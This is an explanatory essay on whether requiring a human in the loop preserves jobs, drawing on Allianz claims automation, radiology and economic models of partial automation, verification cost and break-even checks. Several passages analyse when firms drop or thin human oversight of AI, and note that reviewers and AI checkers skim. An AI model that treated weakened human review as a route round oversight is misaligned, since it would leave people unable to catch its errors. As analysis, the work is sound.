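# Keeping people in AI-assisted work: does requiring a human in the loop preserve jobs?

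## What a human in the loop is and how it could preserve work

A human in the loop is a person who must act or approve before an AI system's output takes effect. Examples include a doctor who must sign off on a diagnosis suggested by software and an insurance clerk who must confirm a payment calculated by software. Companies and governments mostly present the arrangement as a safeguard against machine error, but it can also be used to keep people employed.

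The phrase "human in the loop" predates today's AI. In early engineering diagrams, the loop was a circuit that carried signals from a machine's sensors to a controller and back to its moving parts, and a human operator could be part of it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the term fits office decisions poorly because a decision on a loan or a claim doesn't normally flow back to the source of the information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the current usage to aviation, where the person prevents harm, autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack, and machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. None of these fields put people in the loop to preserve jobs.

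Unions and labour advocates now want laws to require a human in the loop, which they see as vital protection against job loss, according to Khan's (2026) survey of American bills on the subject, *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*. Technology executives also speak of "humans in the loop" when they answer public fears about employment, but Axios points out in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that it is unclear who these humans are and where they fit. Whether the requirement preserves work depends a good deal on those details.

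### One claim handled in three ways

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is in the loop. If the system carries on by default and the person can only stop or change what it does, the person is on the loop. When people are out of the loop, nobody is in a position to stop or change the output before it takes effect.

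An insurance claim shows the difference. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a customer called Laura, in Adelaide, who loses A$250 worth of food in a 20-hour power cut and claims for it online. Since July 2025, the German insurer has run such Australian claims through Nemo, a system of seven AI agents (programs that each carry out one kind of task). A planning agent starts the work and a security agent watches over the data. Three others check that the policy covers spoiled food, that there was a storm, and that the claim shows no signs of fraud. A payout agent works out the sum, and an audit agent writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The professional's review starts less than five minutes after Laura files the claim. The professional is a human in the loop because Laura can't be paid until they approve the claim.

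Suppose Allianz changed one setting, so that each payment went out automatically after an hour unless a handler watching the queue stopped it. The handler would then be a human on the loop, and Laura would get her money even if the handler went home. Baum and Laux point out that moving from "acts if the person approves" to "acts unless the person vetoes" changes the kind of role the person has, although an influential scale of automation treats it as just one more step up. Their category of human on the loop also includes a supervisor who reads the day's log the next morning and adjusts the system, which may help later customers but comes too late for Laura's claim.

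In the third arrangement, the system pays claims without a handler. Allianz already does this in its German pet insurance, where 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, according to *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Cases on which the system was uncertain went to human experts. Customers can still contact a person, but no employee has to review a fully automated claim before it is paid.

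Companies don't keep these terms distinct. The same Allianz page describes its "human-in-the-loop oversight" as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene, which describes people on the loop. Khan warns that businesses can win over the public by saying a human is somewhere in the process while pushing workers into monitoring automated flows. Companies can make the same promise about both arrangements, but only having a human in the loop makes the worker necessary to each decision.

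The requirement that the person be necessary is easy to meet, though. Baum and Laux count someone whose sign-off is mandatory as in the loop, however routine the sign-off is, so a clerk who clicks "approve" all day without reading anything meets their definition.

### Assisting a worker and checking a tool

The definitions so far concern who can stop an output. Economists describe how much work remains for people in terms of partial and full automation. Under partial automation, AI does part of a task and a person does the rest, while full automation leaves no person in the task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as regions of a continuum that starts with no automation. Partial automation therefore ranges from a claims handler who investigates a claim with some help from software to one who spends a few seconds confirming a finished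 decision.

Allianz has examples of both. Besides Nemo, it has Insurance Copilot, which spares claims handlers long searches and repetitive paperwork and flags points they might otherwise miss. Allianz says the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. Copilot therefore helps a person process the claim, while Nemo processes the claim and a person rules on the result. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish between machines helping people and people helping machines. The writer Cory Doctorow, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur" and a person conscripted to assist one a "reverse centaur".

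Both handlers are in the loop by the gate test. They differ in how long they spend on each claim, and probably in whether they form their own view of the case or only react to the view they are shown. The line between the two jobs can also shift. If an assisting tool gets good enough at summarising a file and proposing an answer, the handler who uses it can drift into checking its proposals without any change of job title.

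### What the person is there for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why a lawmaker might require a person in an automated decision. Some have little to do with accuracy, such as giving reasons, showing respect to the people affected, or slowing the machine down. Four purposes matter most for paid work: catching errors, bearing responsibility, providing training feedback and preserving jobs.

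The usual reason for requiring a human in the loop is to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues give the example of MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to look for fraud. With no human involvement, the system flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and began to garnish wages and tax refunds if no answer came. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the comparison suggests that reviewers helped a good deal and still let through many mistakes. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

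Another purpose of keeping a human in the loop is to make someone responsible for mistakes. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it. That works when the person has the power, information and time to decide otherwise. Crootof and colleagues describe what happens when the person has none of these, borrowing the term "liability sponge" for a worker who takes the blame for outcomes beyond their control. Such a worker may be useful to an employer, but the arrangement doesn't protect the customer, and the worker's job carries an unusual risk.

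A person may also be in the loop to teach the system. Anyone who marks an email as spam does this without pay, because the click helps train the filter. Wilson and colleagues stress that these learning loops are not designed to oversee decisions. Teaching the system also looks like a self-defeating way to preserve work, since effective feedback leaves less for a person to correct in the next version of the model.

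A final reason to keep a human in the loop is to preserve jobs. Crootof and colleagues call this the "warm body" role, in which the person only has to be present and the quality of their contribution matters little. They are wary of it because it puts the worker's interests ahead of those of the people the system acts on. For example, keeping human truckers at the wheel would save trucking jobs, but it would also mean more accidents if automated trucks turned out to be safer.

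The same arrangement can serve some of these purposes and not others. A clerk who approves decisions without reading them has a job and can take the blame, but catches no errors and produces approvals that are nearly useless as training data. A few experts who audit a sample of decisions in depth might find many systematic errors while preserving hardly any jobs. A union that wins a human-review clause on safety grounds may therefore improve safety but still lose most of its members. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely state which role they want the person to play, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether the rule has worked.

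### Counting the jobs

The reason is arithmetic. Imagine an office that decides 12,000 claims a month. Each takes a person 30 minutes, so the office needs 6,000 hours of work. If one employee supplies 150 hours a month, that makes 40 employees. In general:

workers needed = claims per month × human hours per claim ÷ hours per worker per month

Then the office brings in an AI system that drafts every decision, and a person reviews each draft for 3 minutes. The 12,000 reviews a month take 600 hours, which is work for 4 people, a tenth of the former staff. A person still makes the final decision on every claim, so the office could truthfully advertise that it keeps a human in the loop.

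To keep all 40 at 3 minutes a claim, the volume would have to rise tenfold, to 120,000 claims a month. Some businesses might grow that much if automation made their service much cheaper. Such growth seems unlikely for spoiled-food claims, which depend mainly on the weather, even though Allianz expects climate change to bring larger volumes.

Review time matters just as much. At 15 minutes a claim the office would need 20 people, and a rule that secured those 15 minutes would save five times as many jobs as one that merely required a signature. Compare a second office, which lets the AI settle half its claims with nobody looking and has people handle the other 6,000 in the old way. That comes to 3,000 hours, or 20 workers. The second office has taken people out of the loop on half its cases and still employs five times as many as the office that kept them in on every case. (The true figure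 might well be higher, since the AI would presumably take the easy claims and leave the slow ones.)

Review time multiplied by volume determines the number of jobs. A rule that a person must approve each decision doesn't set either one, so it only keeps the number of jobs above zero. For people on the loop, the link between volume and jobs is weaker, because one person can watch a dashboard whether the system processes 12,000 claims or 120,000.

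The example leaves out the work of building and maintaining the system. The company may also find other work for its staff to do in the 5,400 hours the system frees each month. Allianz says that Nemo lets staff spend more time on complex or emotionally sensitive cases, and an insurer with a backlog of those could employ its people on them for some time. The office could also go from 40 people to 4 without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave while the AI takes over their tasks. This is known as passive automation.

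Recent industry news is consistent with the arithmetic. *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that postings for entry-level claims adjusters have fallen by 50% since early 2024, though hiring can fall for many reasons. The evidence from Allianz is more direct. One of its executives calls human-in-the-loop "a core principle across all our AI applications", yet Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reports that Allianz Partners, the group's travel and assistance insurer, plans to cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs across Europe and cites AI as a reason. That is up to about 8% of the unit's more than 22,000 employees. Allianz Partners is a different business from the one that pays for spoiled food in Australia, and nothing suggests that Allianz has broken its principle. The principle concerns who makes the decision, so a company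 can follow it with far fewer people.

Opinion on whether a required human role can preserve work falls into four camps. One holds that people will stay because leaving them the hardest part of a task is cheaper than automating it. Another expects firms to remove the human check as soon as the AI makes so few errors that the check costs more than the losses it prevents. Many unions and some lawmakers believe that rules in union contracts or state laws can preserve the role, and several American states have begun to pass such laws. Their critics reply that under these rules a person remains to approve the work but no longer decides anything.

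## The view that firms will keep people because partial automation is cheaper

Many firms may keep people in AI-assisted work even without a rule requiring it, because automating only part of a task can be cheaper than automating all of it. Software may do most of a task cheaply, while the last part costs more to automate than to leave with a person. Li and colleagues conclude that firms will often split tasks between AI and people permanently, rather than as a stage on the way to full automation. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb add that workers who hand part of their job to a machine can become more valuable, because they have more time for the rest.

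### Where a firm stops automating

AI systems get more accurate when developers give them more data, more training and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but each further gain costs more than the one before. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost many times as much as going from poor to good. The wages a firm saves don't rise as steeply, so a firm that keeps improving its AI may reach a point where the next gain in accuracy costs as much as the labour it saves. The firm should stop there, and if the AI still falls short of the accuracy the job requires, a person does the rest.

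Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm pays people $100,000 a year to inspect parts. An AI system that does 80% of the work costs $30,000 a year and saves $80,000. Improving it to do 90% costs another $8,000 and saves another $10,000, so the firm does that too. Automating the last 10% would cost another $40,000 and save only $10,000, so the firm stops at 90% and keeps paying people $10,000 a year to do the rest.

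To estimate how much labour a given accuracy saves, Li and colleagues treat work as a matter of ruling out possibilities. If a scan could show any of eight equally likely conditions, a doctor needs three yes-or-no questions to settle on one. An AI system that narrows the eight to two leaves one question, so it has saved two thirds of the labour. Since people make mistakes too, the AI only has to get as far as a typical worker would:

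share of labour saved = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the AI leaves) ÷ (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty a typical worker leaves)

The share reaches 100% once the AI is as accurate as a typical worker, and then nobody is left in the task. So people in this model finish what the AI couldn't settle. The model has no role for someone who only reviews decisions that the AI already makes as well as a person would.

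The link between uncertainty and working time comes from psychology experiments in which people took longer to react when they had more options to choose from. It's less clear that the link holds for a radiologist, who may have to study the whole scan even if the AI has narrowed the diagnosis to two candidates. In that case partial automation would save less labour than the formula implies.

Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, AI that interprets images, because its scaling laws have been measured well. They took 420 tasks from 263 American occupations, such as inspecting luggage and identifying animals. In late 2023 they asked 3,778 people familiar with these occupations how often workers typically get each task wrong. They call these people domain experts, but recruited them through an online survey platform and required only two years of work experience and familiarity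 with the job. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves and how many categories each judgement has. To find out how much accuracy costs, they trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size, training time and number of categories.

The share of labour saved depended heavily on the number of categories. With two categories, such as "damaged" and "undamaged", a small system saved 80.4% of the labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and twenty times the parameters raised this only to 91.1%. With 500 categories, the small system saved 35.1% and the larger one 75.1%.

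The researchers then asked what each firm would do if it had to build its own system. They found that it would pay to automate 10.8% of the labour cost in these tasks, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. This finding supports the view best, since most of the saving comes from systems that still need a person. But the other 89.2% isn't worth automating. Most of the human work left in this calculation is there because a single firm, usually a small one, can't justify the cost of building an AI system. Much less of it is there because people and AI share the work.

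### What changes when firms share an AI system

In the invented example, the last 10% of the inspection work cost $40,000 to automate. If ten firms with the same task split that bill, each pays $4,000 to save $10,000, and all ten have a reason to remove their inspectors. (Each firm still has to pay for running the system, but that cost was there before.)

Li and colleagues find the same effect on a large scale. When one AI service supplies an industry group, such as all the firms in a narrow line of business, the share of labour cost worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%. When one service supplies the entire American economy, the share reaches 99.6%, and full automation accounts for 95.8%. The researchers treat the economy-wide case as an upper bound and sharing within an industry as the realistic near-term prospect.

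Some tasks remain only partly automated at the industry level, but they leave people little to do. The partly automated systems do 93.4% of the visual work on average. At that level of automation, the 40-person claims office in the earlier example would need two or three people.

Occupations differ widely from the average. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on tasks that computer vision could do, and at industry scale it pays to automate nearly all of that work, almost always fully. They mostly sort what they see into fewer than ten categories. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on such tasks but have to tell apart about 250 kinds of animal, and it pays to automate less than half of that work, with no task automated fully. So the view applies more to people whose work involves many rare categories than to people who make the same simple judgement all day.

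Li and colleagues also estimate that all this amounts to less than 4% of total American pay, even if AI systems are shared across the economy. The figure is low because few jobs consist mainly of looking at things, and it is a poor guide to language models, which can do a much wider range of office work. The paper's claim that partial automation is often the long-run outcome fits its results for firms that build their own AI, but fits its results for shared AI rather badly.

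### How the remaining work can become more valuable

In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans starts from this remark and considers a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents. The lawyer might use the time to understand clients better and work out a stronger strategy, which improves the service and may attract more business. Or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers. The outcome depends on how the tasks in the job relate to each other.

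Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which the quality of the output is the product of the quality of each task, so a bad result on one task spoils good work on the others. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because one rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker can do the rest with more care. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

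A made-up example, not from their paper, shows how this works. Suppose a consultant's report needs research and writing, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and a client pays $1,000 times the product of the two qualities. A worker who concentrates on one task does it at quality 1, but one who has to do both manages only 0.5 on each, so the report is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $250.

Now a machine of quality m does the research and the worker only writes. The product is m × 1, or m. Even a machine of quality 0.3, which is worse at research than the worker was, raises the value from $250 to $300. If machines of the same quality do both tasks, the product is m². The worker therefore adds

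m − m² = m(1 − m)

times the $1,000 at stake. At m = 0.6 this is 0.24, or $240. If the worker's wage is $200, the firm keeps them. At m = 0.9 the worker adds only 0.09, or $90, and the firm is better off with machines alone. Leaving aside the cost of the machines, the switch comes at a quality of about 0.72. The worker writes just as well as before, but the machine's writing is now good enough that the difference no longer covers a wage.

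Higher stakes delay this. If $10,000 depends on the report, the worker adds $900 at m = 0.9, well over the $200, but only $99 at m = 0.99.

The worker adds much more value if the machine improves at research but not at writing. If the machine's writing quality stays at 0.5, the worker adds $300 when its research quality is 0.6 and $450 when it is 0.9. This is the strongest case for the view, because better AI gives the firm more reason to keep the person. It holds only while the person has a task that machines do badly. Gans accepts that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible option.

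Even when the remaining work becomes more valuable, the number of jobs may fall, as it did in the claims office. Imas adds in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that lower prices can prevent this if they increase sales enough.

Firms also have a stronger incentive to automate a task when the job contains few others. Imas compares a management consultant, who does seven or eight different things, with a long-haul truck driver, who mostly drives. A firm that automates one of the consultant's tasks still has to pay a consultant, while automating driving could save the driver's entire wage, so firms will spend more to do it. By this reasoning, a clerk whose only task is to approve AI decisions is in an especially weak position, because automating that task would save the clerk's full salary.

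A reader of Imas's essay pointed out that in jobs with many tasks, firms have little reason to automate the last task until AI can do all the others, so workers may become more and more valuable and then lose their jobs almost overnight. Gans and Goldfarb also expect automation to come in jumps, since automating one task changes the return to automating the next, and firms may adopt several tools at once even if the technology improves smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this clustering, finding that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. Rising pay in an AI-assisted job is therefore a poor guide to how long the job will last.

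### The case of radiology

People often cite radiologists as workers whom AI has helped but not replaced. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later researchers released CheXNet, an AI model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in the magazine Works in Progress, that CheXNet does this more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 700 radiology models.

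Yet the US still had an estimated 31,960 radiologists working as employees in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). *Radiologists*, a careers page from Arizona State University, puts the number at about 32,450 and projects 34,120 by 2035, which would be growth of 5.2% in ten years, slightly more than the 4% that BLS projects for all physicians and surgeons. The apparent rise since 2023 is only about 1.5%, well within the margin of error of the 2023 estimate, so it is safer to say that employment has held steady. A different count, in Briefly's *More Efficiency, More Demand*, shows the profession growing by 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024.

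Head counts would be slow to show a change in any case, because doctors need years of specialist training after medical school. Pay reacts faster, and it has gone up. AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* reports that radiologists' pay rose by 6.6% in 2025, based on a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors. Pay for all physicians rose by an average of 2%, according to Doximity's *Physician Pay Is Up, But Specialty Pay Growth Varies Wildly* (2026). A Medscape survey found that radiologists earned $571,000 on average, the third-highest figure of any specialty, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. Employers are also still looking for more radiologists, with 4,333 radiology job listings in the first quarter of 2026, according to one analysis covered by AuntMinnie.

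All this is what we would expect from the focus mechanism. Radiologists are among the heaviest users of AI in medicine, and reading images is only part of their job. A commenter at Works in Progress pointed out that it takes up 36.4% of their time, according to a chart in Mousa's article. Another commenter, a radiologist, wrote that the tools help with tedious jobs like finding lung nodules and rib fractures but are nowhere near making complex diagnoses, and looked forward to having more time for those.

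But there are at least two other explanations, one of which is the law. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, objects that patients aren't legally allowed to replace a human radiologist with AI. If the law is what protects radiologists, they are an example of a rule preserving work, and their survival is weak evidence of what hospitals would do if free to choose the cheapest option. The legal barrier isn't complete across medicine, since regulators have cleared a few products, such as IDx-DR, to work without a physician reading the image.

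The other explanation is a shortage of radiologists. Radiology Business' *Radiology rises to the No. 3 highest paid specialty, surpassing cardiology* mentions this shortage and a backlog of requests for scans. When more patients are waiting than doctors can handle, a tool that saves time shortens the queue and nobody loses a job. Cheaper and faster reading may have increased demand, as this view holds, but the backlog could also have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. The pay figures can't settle this, because radiology came only ninth for pay growth in Doximity's survey, and the specialty that came first, interventional radiology, involves performing procedures on patients.

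Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Willison quotes on a software blog, knew of no specific task at which radiologists still beat AI, even though the number of radiologists was growing. He concludes that a job may be more than a bundle of separate tasks. If so, economists' models could overpredict job losses. But his observation also weakens the O-ring argument somewhat, because that argument depends on people being better at whatever work is left. I prefer to read the radiologist's comment and Narayanan's remark as describing different things, one about tasks that someone has isolated and tested, the other about a diagnosis that draws on many of them at once.

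### How the assumptions hold up in 2026

The O-ring argument takes the quality of the machine as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, consider an economy in which machines improve as they collect more data. They find that if tasks can't easily stand in for one another and machine productivity keeps growing without limit as data accumulates, automation is eventually complete. People lose even the bottlenecks, the tasks that limit everything else, because the tasks at which machines lag attract a larger share of the investment, so machines catch up there too. The process is slow, however, and people's share of tasks shrinks ever more gradually, so even if the theory is right, a worker in mid-career might retire before automation is complete.

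The argument from costly accuracy depends on how good an AI system is before a firm pays to improve it. Li and colleagues based their cost estimates on small models, the largest with 88 million parameters, which they trained further for each task. They note that much larger models would trivially reach full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity. They also acknowledge that firms can start from a general-purpose model that someone else has trained, which is already good enough for some tasks. As such models improve, they meet the standard set by human error rates on more tasks, without the firm paying for the extra accuracy.

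General-purpose models have improved a great deal since the survey of late 2023, and developers now test them on realistic professional work as well as on narrow exercises. OpenAI's GDPval test, for example, covers 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that contribute heavily to the American economy (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The Carnegie overview presents such tests as support for the view that AI will take over the full range of white-collar tasks. Radiology shows that a model can do well on a set of tasks without being able to do the whole job, but the case for keeping people depends on multi-step tasks like these.

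The weakest assumption seems to be that each firm pays to develop its own AI. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell the use of their models at a set price, as Li and colleagues point out, so thousands of firms share the cost of development. This also undermines the argument that high accuracy costs too much. The last few points of accuracy may be extremely expensive for the developer, but that protects a worker only if the worker's own employer has to pay for them.

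Firms still can't easily share the costs of connecting AI to their own records, reorganising work around it and dealing with cases that nobody else has. Li and colleagues found few ready-made services for particular industries, and until those exist, small firms with unusual tasks may well find it cheaper to keep people. AI can also be useful without taking over any task. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model it as a tool that makes people more productive or lets them do work they lacked the skill for. They say this is closer to how people mostly use AI at present.

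People might keep working even if AI could do everything, because computing power would still be scarce, according to a paper reported in Fortune (2026). Computing power would go to the work that matters most for growth, and people would do the less important jobs. Average wages could be higher than today, although labour's relative role in the economy would shrink. That would be good for employment, but it gives little support to keeping a person in the loop on important decisions, since those might be the ones most worth buying computing power for.

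## The view that firms will remove the human check

Other writers expect firms to drop the human check once it becomes the slow or expensive part of the work. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, made an early case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts his 2012 argument that advanced AI could and should by default be a tool. A tool AI works out what to do and leaves a person to do it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent AI takes the action itself. Gwern argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, because customers want to reach their destination and directions are only a substitute for that.

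Part of the argument is that a human check limits speed. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest step of a process increasingly limits the whole as the other steps get faster. If a person takes a share h of the total time, even an infinitely fast machine can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern gives the example of a high-frequency trading system in which a human overseer causes half the delay. Better software can never make the system more than twice as fast unless the firm removes the overseer. The incentive to shorten or remove the check, called bottleneck pressure, grows as the AI speeds up.

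The pressure to remove the human check doesn't grow equally everywhere. Allianz's AI agents take up to five minutes to prepare Laura's spoiled-food claim. If the professional then spent five minutes reviewing it, faster agents could at best halve Laura's wait, and few people would change insurer over five minutes. But a trading firm can lose its whole profit in less than a second.

Gwern also expects people to become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people left most of the play to the machines and picked between moves suggested by several programs. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided the games. Chess is a favourable case for this argument because every game has a clear result within hours,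 whereas few employers find out so quickly whether their staff have made things better or worse. Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the change, but says there will always be pressure to make it.

### When a check pays for itself

A firm that cares only about money will compare the cost of a check with the losses it prevents. To illustrate this with invented numbers, let p be the AI's error rate, q the share of errors that the person catches, and D the loss from each error that gets through. The check pays while

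p × q × D > cost of the check

Suppose a claims handler costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on each claim, so a check costs $5. The handler catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs the insurer $500. If the AI gets 4% of claims wrong, the check saves an average of 0.04 × 0.8 × $500 = $16 a claim, more than the $5 it costs. If the AI improves until it gets only 0.5% wrong, the check saves an average of $2. The insurer then loses an average of $3 on each claim the handler checks, even though the handler still catches 80% of errors.

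The switch comes at the break-even error rate:

break-even error rate = cost of the check ÷ (q × D) = $5 ÷ (0.8 × $500) = 1.25%

If an office handles 12,000 claims a month with an error rate of 0.5%, dropping the human check would save $60,000 in wages. It would also let through another 48 errors, which would cost $24,000.

A checker who catches fewer errors loses their job sooner. If the handler catches only 40% of errors, the break-even rate doubles to 2.5%, so an AI that is wrong 2% of the time would already be good enough to replace them. The share caught may also fall as the AI improves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI-written software, argues that it becomes rational to skim when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for a reviewer who means to be careful. If the share caught does fall, the break-even rate rises as the AI's error rate drops,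 and the two meet sooner.

One reply is that the law can raise D, the cost of a missed error. If liability raised it to $5,000 for the insurer, the break-even error rate would drop to 0.125%. The check would again be worth having at an error rate of 0.5%, since it would save $20 a claim. This would delay the check's removal for as long as the AI takes to improve from one error in 80 claims to one in 800.

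A check can cost more than wages, though. If waiting for approval costs the insurer another $3 a claim in lost business, the break-even rate rises from 1.25% to 2%. Even without any delay, if handlers wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, at $500 each, that adds almost $5 to the cost of a check and raises the break-even rate to about 2.5%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads financial documents. A person should review an item only if

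AI error rate > error rate after review + (cost of review ÷ loss per error)

If 0.5% of items are still wrong after a person has reviewed them, even a free review is useless once the AI's own error rate falls to 0.5%. The paper adds that no single threshold suits every item, because mistakes differ in how much they cost and reviewers differ in how many they catch.

Firms can also check only the claims that the AI marks as uncertain. Suppose the AI gets 60 of the month's 12,000 claims wrong, and 48 of those errors are among the 1,200 it marks as uncertain. Checking those 1,200 claims costs $6,000 and saves $19,200, so it is still worth the cost. But it takes 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job, while checking every claim takes 1,000 hours, or nearly seven jobs. Allianz's pet insurance already works much like this.

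Working out the break-even point is harder in practice. For payment fraud, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) also counts the fraud that the system blocks but a reviewer would have missed, and the trouble it causes honest customers by blocking them. Firms may also be wrong about the error rate itself. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers that checked AI drafts. When the instructions gave the true error rate, almost every reviewer checked everything or nothing, and they switched between the two near the break-even rate. When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, reviewers checked less and let more errors through. Managers may behave differently from AI reviewers, but a firm that trusts a vendor's overstated accuracy figure could make the same mistake and drop a check that is still worth its cost.

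A rule that binds all competitors would answer part of Gwern's argument, because no firm could undercut the others by dropping the check. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) suggests that firms might gain from some common restraint. In its model, competing firms automate more than is best for them as a group, because automation reduces the income workers can spend. Every firm can see this happening, but they all over-automate anyway.

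But the break-even rate doesn't depend on competition. At an error rate of 0.5%, a monopoly insurer would also save $3 a claim by dropping the check. If the law required a check, it could save $4.50 by cutting the review from five minutes to thirty seconds.

### When the work gets cheaper but checking doesn't

So far the cost of a check has stayed the same while the AI improved. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the two costs as a race. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

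cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The outcome of a piece of work may be known within milliseconds, as when a compiler rejects faulty code, or only after years, as with a venture capital investment. Catalini and colleagues count this whole period towards the cost of checking because whoever approves the work remains answerable for it until then, even if reading the file took five minutes. Experience can lower the cost because experts can often judge work without waiting for the outcome, but experts also charge more. An expert who is twice as fast as a colleague but earns three times as much per hour makes each check 50% more expensive.

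A firm automates a task when the AI costs less than a worker. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. For example, if AI can affordably do eight of a firm's ten tasks and people can affordably verify five, the gap is 30%. More computing power raises the share that AI can do but not the share that people can verify. Catalini and colleagues also expect people's capacity to verify to shrink, because junior staff lose the work they would have learned from and experts' corrections help train their replacements.

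The firm could leave those three tasks to people, but Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to automate them without the check, because a firm keeps all the savings and bears only part of the harm. Suppose each missed error in the insurance example still does $500 of damage, but customers bear $400 of it. The insurer then loses only $100 per missed error, so its break-even rate rises from 1.25% to 6.25%. At an error rate of 4%, it would make more money by dropping a $5 check that prevents $16 of damage.

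Catalini and colleagues therefore want strict liability and compulsory insurance, so that firms pay for the harm they cause. They expect firms to keep hiring expert verifiers where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence. But a firm that is liable for errors can buy insurance or inspect a sample instead of having a person read every decision. Catalini and colleagues consider sampling inevitable as the volume of AI work grows. Liability may therefore protect customers better than it protects checkers' jobs.

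The firm can also use a second AI system to check the first. In the insurance example, if the first system is wrong 2% of the time, a human check saves $8 and costs $5. If the second system catches half of the errors for a few cents, the human check saves only $4, which is less than it costs. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots, which would leave the firm overconfident. A person who could spot the errors that both systems miss would be worth keeping, but the firm may not know that those errors exist.

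Some customers may pay extra for human involvement. Catalini and colleagues expect labels such as "human-made" and "human-approved" to command higher prices when machine output is everywhere, because they are costly to fake. If policyholders paid an extra $5 a claim for a human decision, that income would cover the cost of the check even if the AI never made a mistake. Unlike the savings from catching errors, it wouldn't shrink as the AI improved. However, the prediction rests on theory rather than sales figures, and it seems more plausible for live theatre and handmade goods, which the paper also discusses, than for a spoiled-food claim.

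The theory depends heavily on the assumption that checking will stay slow. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that checking is already much easier than doing in some fields, such as mathematical proof, and that better tools could help experts see what an AI system has done. If such tools cut the five-minute review to one minute, the break-even rate would fall from 1.25% to 0.25%. The insurer would then keep its human check for longer, but would need only a fifth as many people to do it.

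### Why a person in the middle costs more

A firm may remove people even from a step that they do better than the AI. Demirer and colleagues model work as a sequence of steps and let the AI carry out several in a row, which they call a chain. A person checks only what comes out at the end, and if it is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. The expected cost in human time is

time to prompt and check once ÷ probability that the AI gets every step right

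Their example has three steps, and the times can be read as minutes:

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to prompt and check the AI | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the first two take less time for a person and the third takes less time for the AI, for a total of 25 + 6 + 4 ÷ 0.9, or 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three in a chain, the total is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI fails at the second step 70% of the time, but the firm still prefers to use it there because a person doing that step would break the chain, and the firm would again have to spend 25 minutes on the first step.

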